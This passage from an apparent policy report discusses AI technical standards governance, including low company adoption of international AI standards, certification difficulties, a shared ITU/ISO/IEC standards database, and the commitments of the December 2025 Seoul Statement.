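In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw argue that the European Commission, rather than formal bodies or consortia, should oversee the most contested digital standards. It would do this through "common specifications", the rules it can write itself, which would put politically accountable officials in charge of political choices. In February 2026, however, the Commission had no plans for common specifications on AI and said it might issue guidance instead.

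### Whether anyone uses the standards

A division of labour helps only if companies adopt the resulting standards. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that few companies use international AI standards. The main exception was ISO/IEC 42001, for which Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business have certificates. No public dataset shows who uses which standard, so it is hard to tell whether this has changed since 2025.

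In some industries, a few large buyers can force their suppliers to get certified, as a supermarket chain can with food producers. Advanced AI has a few large sellers and many customers in different fields, so no single buyer has that much power. Models also change so often that a certificate for one may soon lose its value. Certifying the developer's management process avoids this problem, but customers learn less about the model.

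Interviewees also felt overwhelmed by the number of overlapping documents. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* (2025) describes a shared database of AI standards that ITU, ISO and IEC launched in July 2025. The database began with standards from those three, the IEEE and the Internet Engineering Task Force, and is open to others. If consortia and safety institutes added their specifications, users could more easily find a test to go with a formal standard.

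### The Seoul Statement

The leaders of the three bodies had a chance to respond to these complaints at the International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025. There they issued the Seoul Statement, which is separate from the governments' Seoul Declaration of 2024. According to ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025), ISO, IEC and ITU made four commitments:

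- to include "socio-technical dimensions", meaning how AI interacts with people and society, in their standards
- to deepen their understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other
- to strengthen an inclusive community of stakeholders that develops and applies AI standards
- to improve cooperation between the public and private sectors on AI training and skills

The first two commitments involve the bodies further in value-laden questions, where many of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees doubted the bodies' competence. The third and fourth deal with participation. However, the full text in ITU's *Outcome of the International AI Standards Summit 2025* (2026) has no deadlines or budget, and does not mention faster procedures, training compute or incident reporting.

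Attendance at the summit was by personal invitation, according to Tech.eu's *The Seoul Statement paves the way for European AI standards* (2025). ISO had expected more than 300 people from 65 countries, but ITU later counted about 270 from 49 countries.

Members decide which topics the three organisations take up, so the organisations could not have promised a standard on training compute. They also did not promise travel grants for poorer members or public lists of who sits on each committee, although they could have.
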